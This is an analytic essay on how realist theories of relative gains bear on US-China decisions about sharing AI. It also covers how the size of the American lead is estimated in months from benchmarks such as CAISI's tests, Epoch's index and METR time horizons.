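# Uncertainty about the size of AI capability gaps and its effect on sharing decisions

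## Sharing AI with a rival and the fear of relative gains

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In 2025 and 2026, companies in the United States and China built most of them, and each government regards the other as its main AI rival. Both still have reasons to share some of the technology. Sales bring in money, a badly secured model can harm people in both countries, and a government that shares nothing can expect little in return. The argument against sharing is that it helps the rival catch up.

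The strength of that case depends on two quantities. One is the capability gap, the difference between what the leader's and the follower's best AI models can do. It can be measured in test scores or in months, and in months it is the leader's lead or the follower's lag. The other is the narrowing, which is how much smaller the leader's lead would be at a given date with sharing than without it. Governments don't know either quantity well, because many tests stop separating strong models once all of them score near the maximum, companies hold back some of their best models, and scores depend on how hard the testers try.

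The fear of helping a rival more than oneself is much older than AI. Political scientists debated it at length in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with trade and arms in mind, and their arguments apply fairly well to sharing AI.

### What a state can share, and who decides

A transfer is anything that gives a rival an AI capability it lacked, whether through sharing, sale or theft. The fullest transfer is of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the original owner cannot take the copy back. Access through an interface gives away much less, because the model stays on the developer's computers and the developer can log requests, refuse them or close the account. A rival can still gain some capability by collecting the model's answers and training its own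 model on them, a technique called distillation.

A buyer doesn't learn how to build a model from chips, but a developer needs large numbers of them to train one and serve it to users, so their effect comes later and depends on how the buyer uses them. Safety methods are techniques for keeping a model within its instructions, spotting misuse or guarding weights against theft. Some of them also raise capability, even though they look like the easiest thing to share. Researchers developed training on human ratings of a model's answers partly to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Sharing test results transfers the least capability, though a rival can learn from them how far behind it is and which abilities are within reach.

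In the United States, private companies own the models and usually decide whether to publish weights and whom to sell access to. The government's main means of control is the export licence, which the Commerce Department uses to control sales of advanced chips to China. China also requires licences to export listed technologies, while several Chinese companies publish weights for anyone to download. So a government that "shares AI" with a rival is mostly permitting someone else to sell or publish it. Governments have more control over sharing test results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government bodies that test models themselves, although what they may share depends partly on their agreements with developers.

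### Who will gain more

Realists explain world politics as the result of states trying to survive under anarchy, where no authority above them can enforce promises. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of modern realism. In a passage that Joseph Grieco quotes in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Waltz wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" as well as "Will both of us gain?" If the gain is split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to carry out a policy meant to damage or destroy the other.

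A state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets compared with its own earlier position, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. Grieco was writing against a group of scholars, including Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who accepted that states live under anarchy but argued that they could still cooperate. Their favourite model was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Repeating the game gives a player who looks only at its own total good reason to cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) explains the debate with a version in which each player loses 1 when both cooperate and 5 when both defect, so over three rounds each loses 3 or 15. Grieco objected that states also look at their partner's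 gains, because those gains can become a threat later.

Grieco turned this into a formula for a state's utility, the value it puts on an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state's utility from a deal is V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the difference. When k is zero, only the absolute gain counts. If V = 4 and W = 6, both sides gain, but the partner gains more. With k = 1, the state's utility is 4 − 1 × 2 = 2, so the deal is still worthwhile. With k = 2, it is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, and the state is indifferent. If k is above 2, the state refuses the deal, even though it would gain 4.

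Grieco compared k with a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's arms-race model that represents how strongly one state believes it must match increases in another's weapons. He expected k to vary with the relationship and to stay above zero even among allies. Keohane thought relative gains impeded cooperation only where states pursue goods such as status, which one side can have only at the other's expense. The political scientist Charles Lipson thought they mattered only in security relationships. AI is hard to classify under either of these narrower views because the same models serve commerce, prestige and armed forces.

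The evidence Grieco cited came largely from friendly states. According to the accounts he drew on, plans for a European monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Norway dropped its opposition to Scandinavian trade cooperation once it worried less about its share compared with Sweden's, and Sweden helped by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would support Norwegian industry. Side-payments like this have a large effect in the formula because they both raise the state's own gain and reduce its partner's lead. In the example with k = 2, a payment of 0.5 from the partner makes V = 4.5 and W = 5.5, and the state's utility rises from 0 to 2.5.

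Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) identifies two faults in the formula that matter for AI. The first is that it contradicts Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more, whatever its own absolute gain. But if a state expects 25 units and its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Under the formula, a state with a modest fear of relative gains can therefore accept a very unequal deal. Grieco's prose rules such deals out, but the formula is more plausible.

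Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out the status quo. A state may hate that its ally gains far more from an alliance than it does and still sign if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. It may also refuse a deal in which it gains more than its partner because it prefers things as they are. This is easy to fix by comparing the utility of the deal with the utility of having no deal, but that comparison is harder for AI because the rival keeps improving whether or not anyone helps it. The rival would soon have had some of what a transfer gives it anyway, so the loss from sharing is best measured in months of lead.

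### When the partner's gain is a guess

The calculation so far assumes that the state knows W, the partner's gain. With V still at 4 and k at 1.5, a partner's gain of 6 gives the state a utility of 4 − 3 = 1, so it should accept. If the state mistakenly believes the partner would gain 7, it calculates a utility of 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 and refuses a deal it should have accepted. A more fearful state has less margin for error, because it accepts only when W is below V(1 + 1/k). With V = 4, that limit is 8 at k = 1, 6 at k = 2 and 5 at k = 4.

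A state can also make the opposite mistake. If it believes W is 6 when it is really 7, it will sign an agreement it would have refused had it known. Uncertainty without bias doesn't change the average utility in Grieco's formula. If the partner's gain is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the average gain is 6 and utility is either 7 or −5. The average utility is then 1, the same as when the state knew that W was 6.

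Honest uncertainty alone does not make the state refuse, but it can if the state fears falling behind more than it values being ahead. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because, in his view, they mind a partner pulling ahead much more than they enjoy pulling ahead themselves. In the extreme version, a gap in the state's favour adds nothing, so the good case is worth 4 instead of 7, the bad case is still −5, and the average is −0.5. The state refuses, even though its estimate of the partner's gain is right on average and its sensitivity has not changed. A government that plans for the worst case refuses more readily.

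In an AI deal, W depends on the capability gap. Weights are worth little to a follower that trails by a few weeks, but they may be worth most of a year's progress to one that trails by a year, if it has the chips to run them. A leader that overestimates its lead will therefore tend to overestimate what a transfer of weights would give away. Its sensitivity to relative gains may fall, however, since a government that believes it is far ahead can probably be more relaxed about them. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

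Waltz wrote about uncertainty over intentions. He argued that even two states with no hostile plans will hesitate to cooperate, because neither can be sure of the other's future intentions and actions. In Grieco's terms, that doubt belongs in k, while doubt about how good the rival's models are, and how much a transfer would improve them, belongs in W. Better measurement might reduce the doubt about W, but it would not directly reduce the doubt about intentions.

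### Two limits on the argument

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) objected to the idea that states have a built-in preference for relative gains. He built a game in which states care only about their own absolute payoffs and varied the constraints they face, most importantly the cost of using force. If that cost is low enough for states to consider fighting, a partner that gains more now can use its advantage to attack later, so a state must watch its partner's gains even though it cares only about its own payoff. If the cost is too high, that reason disappears and cooperation becomes possible, even though the states' preferences are the same in both cases.

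Miller takes the main lesson of Powell's work to be that concern for relative gains itself needs explaining, because scholars had mistaken an effect of the security environment for a cause. In a later review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell allowed that Grieco's two-part utility might hold for a particular model but denied that it holds for all models. On that reading, k, the weight a state puts on relative gains, summarizes the state's situation. It is high where a rival can easily convert gains into force and low where the rival cannot.

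Powell's point suggests that the dispute over sharing AI depends on how a lead could be used militarily. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so open war between them would be extremely destructive, which should lower k. AI might raise k again if a modest advantage, in cyber operations for example, could do serious damage without starting a war. Two people could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about sharing if one thinks a lead in AI would be militarily decisive and the other thinks it would mostly mean better software.

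Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. He showed that they matter much less if the underlying situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less again with more than two competitors. The earlier example can be extended to illustrate the effect of a third competitor. If a third state stays out of the deal and gains nothing, the first state can compare its gain with the average of the other two. That average is 3, which is below its own gain of 4, so at k = 2 its utility rises from 0 to 4 + 2 = 6. The first state still loses a little ground to its partner, but this matters less because it also gains ground on the state outside the deal.

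Snidal's argument is hard to apply to AI because frontier development is close to the two-state case. He allows that relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the central actors, as they are here. Adding a third state reduces the leader's concern about relative gains only if the leader regards that state as a competitor, and Washington does not worry about a British lead the way it worries about a Chinese one.

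Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed the result itself, arguing that states care about percentage gains rather than the absolute amounts compared in the earlier analysis, and that new states usually appear when an old one breaks up. With those two changes, relative-gains concerns can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states grows. The distinction between percentage and absolute gains matters somewhat for AI. If a leader stands at 100 on some scale of capability and a follower at 80, an exchange that gives each of them 10 moves the follower from 80 per cent of the leader's level to about 82. The exchange is equal in absolute terms but slightly reduces the leader's proportional lead.

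Grieco did not accept either limit. In a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), he charged that Snidal's assumptions allowed Snidal to avoid confronting the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's account still seems more useful for AI, because it explains why the fear arises and when it should weaken. Snidal's helps less while there are only two serious contenders.

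The scholars in this debate argued mainly about how much a gap should count, but in AI the size of the gap is also in doubt. This uncertainty may lead governments to overestimate the loss from sharing. If so, a shared capability assessment, meaning a measurement that rivals make together or accept in common, could reduce their fear. Scholars in Keohane's tradition might expect this, since they hold that institutions help by supplying information. The arithmetic suggests that an assessment could help, because a narrower range of estimates for W removes the refusals that come from caution alone. But a good measurement may also show that the rival would gain more than anyone had feared, and so lead a government to refuse when it would otherwise have shared.

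## How a lead in AI is measured in months

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI in 2026 ranged from about two months to about nine. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how good the models are. The rest arises because people use "the gap" for results based on different models, different tests and different ways of counting time.

### Points and months

If the leader's best model solves 80 per cent of the tasks in a test and the follower's solves 60 per cent, the score gap is 20 points. A government can't tell from that gap alone how long the follower would take to close it, and 20 points on one test may represent far more progress than 20 points on another.

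A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the same score. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. The lag does not depend on how well the best proprietary model scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best at the time, scored 60, and the lag would have been the same if it had scored 90.

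A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the follower is 12 points behind, the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 1.5. The leader passed the follower's current level 12/2 = 6 months ago, but the follower will need 12/1.5 = 8 months to reach the leader's. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found a larger difference between the two lags in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 about five months behind on the backward-looking measure and Chinese developers nine to eleven months behind on the forward-looking one.

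For a government considering sharing its best model, the forward-looking lag better measures the lead it would give up, because it is roughly how long the rival would otherwise have had to wait for a comparable model. But nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking lag. Forward-looking figures are forecasts that depend on guesses about the rival's chips, its talent and how much AI will speed up its research.

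The gap also varies by subject. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. The model scored 93.1 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, slightly above the 91.8 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5, but 40.0 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. Any single estimate of the model's lag therefore depends on how much weight hacking is given relative to maths.

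### Models as students, tasks as exam questions

Averaging percentage scores is a poor way to combine tests, because a rise from 50 to 55 per cent may take much less progress than a rise from 90 to 95, and models often haven't all taken the same tests. Examiners have long had a similar problem with students who sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory. This method uses the whole table of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

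CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. If its ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is 88 per cent, and if it is 2 units below, 12 per cent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results.

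The formula is easier to interpret in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). If one model's ability is 1 unit higher than another's, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds and a 200-point lead about three times. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

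The method assumes that a single number, θ, can describe a model's ability. That assumption fails for a model that does well at maths and badly at hacking. Its θ falls somewhere in between, and the exact value depends on how heavily each subject counts. CAISI gives each subject equal weight, which is reasonable but not the only option.

### Turning ability into a date

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the leader has rarely released a model exactly as good as the follower's. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the capability index of Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.45. American models therefore passed Kimi's level at some point between those two releases, so the lag could be anywhere from five months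 to a little over eight.

A trend line avoids having to choose between the two neighbours. CAISI plots the ability of each model that set a new record for its country against its release date, then fits one straight line for the United States and another for China. The lines start from OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which equals the score gap divided by the number of points the American line rises each month.

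scaling01 also prefers trend lines, partly because they show whether the gap is growing. Their disadvantage is that they smooth over sudden changes, so a follower that has just made a real leap will look further behind than it is until more releases confirm the leap.

### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on 1 May. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved and includes Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, for comparison.

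| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
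| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All domains | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek in estimated ability. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 13 times DeepSeek's. The resulting difference in success rates depends on the task. On a task where DeepSeek has a 10 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 59 per cent. If DeepSeek already has a 95 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should have more than 99 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect with a test of a few dozen questions.

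CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and the trend lines for the two countries were also roughly eight months apart. The score gap fits this estimate fairly well. If the American frontier rose from around 800 in August to 1260 in April, it gained about 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for each model is 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that rate, so running a limited number of tasks adds little error.

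The choice of tests matters much more. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on three benchmarks and by 7 or fewer on the other six. It beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three maths tests, so a reader who saw only those four results would conclude that it had overtaken a model released eleven weeks earlier. But the maths results are weak evidence of parity, because all three models score above 90 per cent on tests that are close to saturation.

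### Why DeepSeek's own figure was lower

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated that it was behind by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It based this on standard reasoning benchmarks, on which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's data more favorably than DeepSeek did, concluding that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months.

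A mistake in running the model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two organizations selected their tests differently. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results and included two held-out tests. In one, PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that only a few outside parties may have seen.

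DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. DeepSeek may have trained heavily on problems like the public ones, which would raise its score on SWE-Bench Verified without improving its general ability. Or PortBench may be better at separating strong models. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has published.

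CAISI is a US government body and built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst. The news site The Decoder suggested in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. But the ARC Prize Foundation built the third test, and DeepSeek was 33 points behind on that too, so bias in CAISI's own tests can't fully explain the result. Eight months seems a fair estimate for someone worried about hacking and long software tasks. For standard reasoning problems, DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months is more reasonable.

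### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI's widely used figure of four months measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models since January 2026, regardless of country. An open American model counts as a follower, and a closed Chinese model counts as a leader. Since the strongest open models of 2026 were Chinese, people often quote the figure as if it measured the gap between the United States and China. It also leaves out V4 Pro, which had no score on Epoch's index.

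The index uses item response theory too, with a second number for each benchmark that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is lenient, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

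The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Under Epoch's rule, a gap of this size corresponds to a lag of only four months.

Epoch thinks four months may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

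### Percentages that don't convert into months

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent (1,503 to 1,464), on the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

The percentage gap means very little because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 per cent. The 39-point gap is more informative. Under the usual Elo formula, it means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. CAISI's 460-point gap is on a similar scale but refers to the odds of solving a task. Two models can both please voters with their answers to everyday questions and still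 differ greatly on difficult work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

By its figures, the gap between open and closed models was 49 points, larger than the gap between the countries. The top Chinese model on the Arena, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, outscored the best open-weight model, GLM-5, which is another reason to keep Epoch's comparison separate from the national one.

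Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, also reports the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent by October. The downward trend is informative, but converting 3 per cent into months requires knowing how quickly the leading models gain 3 per cent.

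### Estimates since the summer

A single model, such as GLM-5.2, can have several lags, depending on what is tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model with American models overall and in cyber alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, covered both short hacking tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

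| Who measured | What they measured | Closest American models | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Three weeks to two months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
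| AISI | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two government institutes agree on short cyber tasks despite using different tests, which is reassuring. AISI's results differ by almost three months between short tasks and long attacks, though it considers the ranges used to test long attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests, so the cyber lag seems to have shrunk. AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is a question about the forward-looking lag.

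CAISI estimated China's overall lag at eight months in May and six in July, but some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the domains covered. The July estimate left out abstract reasoning, in which DeepSeek had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5 in May.

Later estimates are further apart. In October, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, as putting the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Ahmed was describing a risk, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but a backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month. If Zhang was right in early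 October, the lag could not reach nine months before April 2027, even if Chinese developers released nothing better in the meantime.

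## Why tests leave the size of the lead uncertain

Most errors in measuring the American lead make it look smaller than it is. Some of them can make it look larger, depending on who picks the tests and who can see which models.

### Scores near the top of a test

Two models with similar scores on one test can score far apart on a harder one. When CAISI gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same graduate-level science questions, they scored 96 and 90 per cent. GPT-5.5 got 24 questions right for each one it got wrong and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 9, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 2.7 times as high. Under CAISI's method that ratio is the same for every question, so on a harder test, with a difficulty halfway between the two models' ability levels, they would score about 62 and 38 per cent. The ratio equals about 170 points on CAISI's scale, or roughly three months of progress at the pace of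 the American frontier between August 2025 and April 2026.

The easy test is also noisier relative to the gap it measures. With 100 questions, the six-point gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it could well be luck. On the harder test, the 24-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, which is much more convincing. Testers would need more than four times as many easy questions to be equally sure which model is better.

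Faulty questions make this worse. Suppose 3 of the 100 questions have a wrong answer key, so that a perfect model would score 97. The two models then solved 96 and 90 of the 97 sound questions. Their odds of solving a sound question are 96 to 1 and about 13 to 1, so the ratio is about 7.5 instead of 2.7. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which ratio is right.

Measuring the lead in months should be less vulnerable to distortion than measuring it in points, because a backward-looking lag depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the top of the scale is compressed. But chance can change the order when scores are only a point or two apart, so a strict comparison can overstate or understate the lag. Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up errs towards a shorter lag, especially when the tests separate the models poorly.

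### Running out of hard tasks

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability in hours instead of percentages. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is the model's time horizon. The scale has no maximum, but any set of tasks has a longest one. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

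Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that month, was already near the limit. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the interval covers about 13 months of progress, more than the nine-month lag that Ahmed thought Chinese models might fall to. The lower end of the interval is also barely above the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, which is two and a half months older.

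In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that figure doubles about every 3.6 months. They also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, so human performance is becoming a poor yardstick in the areas where AI is strongest.

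Tests are also uninformative when every model fails them, which can happen with work that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If American models had better research judgement than Chinese ones, the evaluation-design task would not yet show it.

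Harder tests cost more too. *GPQA* cost around a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. By the same account, two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. That is a lot for a university group, but a government deciding whether to share frontier AI could readily afford it.

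Individual time horizons are also shakier than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is good news for anyone measuring a lead, because a lead depends on the ratio between two horizons:

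lead in months = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

If the leader manages 27-hour tasks and the follower 9-hour tasks, the leader is 1.58 doublings ahead. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lead of about 5.7 months. If the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are all too high by the same factor, the ratio is still 3 and the lead doesn't change.

The formula assumes every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails for short tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula would therefore overstate one weak model's lead over another. Above 30 minutes, doublings are about equally hard, so frontier models are less affected.

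Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons derived from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from their own internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks exaggerate American and Chinese models equally, the measured lead is unaffected. But if Chinese developers train more heavily on tasks that resemble public tests, benchmarks will exaggerate their models' abilities more, and the true lead will be larger than it looks. Naam's comparison can't show whether the exaggeration differs between the two countries because it covers only American companies.

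### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as rapidly erasing America's lead. In blind comparisons on the Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, and it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. Axios noted that the model had been available for only hours and warned that early results might overstate its reliability.

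scaling01 calculated the lag on two composite indexes, each in several ways.

| Index | What the lag measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Backward-looking, from trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch | Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch | Backward-looking, from trend lines | 6.1 |
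| Epoch | Forward-looking, on Moonshot's trend | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |
| Epoch | Forward-looking, on Z.ai's trend | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |
| Epoch | Forward-looking, on China's overall trend | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

The top estimate comes from release dates. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old. On Epoch's index, the same model is about three times as far behind.

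The Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes give different estimates of the lead mainly because they use different mixes of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at coding. Epoch's index gives more credit for hard tests that separate strong models. K3 did poorly on one of these, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. If recent trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

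Part of the difference comes from how the indexes are scaled. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, so scores bunch together near its ends, while Epoch's scale has no upper limit. When scaling01 corrected for the bunching, the average error in predicting one index from the other fell by 37 per cent. The corrected prediction for K3 on Epoch's scale was still too high, at 158.3, compared with the 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from individual benchmarks.

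Developers can shift the result further by choosing what to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or long documents. A follower has a reason to publish the tests it does well on, so a lag estimated from its launch material will usually be too short. A tester who wanted to make the follower look weak could instead choose the subjects it does worst on.

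Epoch AI's own scores broadly support the longer estimate of 5.3 months, the upper end of scaling01's range. K3 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3-Codex (155.9), which both came out on 5 February, 5.3 months before K3. The lower end, 4.4 months, assumes that GPT-5.4 Pro is the next model above K3, which isn't quite right on these scores.

The precision is misleading, though. K3's score is scaling01's own preliminary calculation from a handful of benchmarks, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. An American model first passed the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026, so the lag could be from just under three months to just over seven. The American scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has an interval from 153.1 to 164.2. But errors in the index probably move many models up or down together, which would make comparisons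 between them somewhat more reliable.

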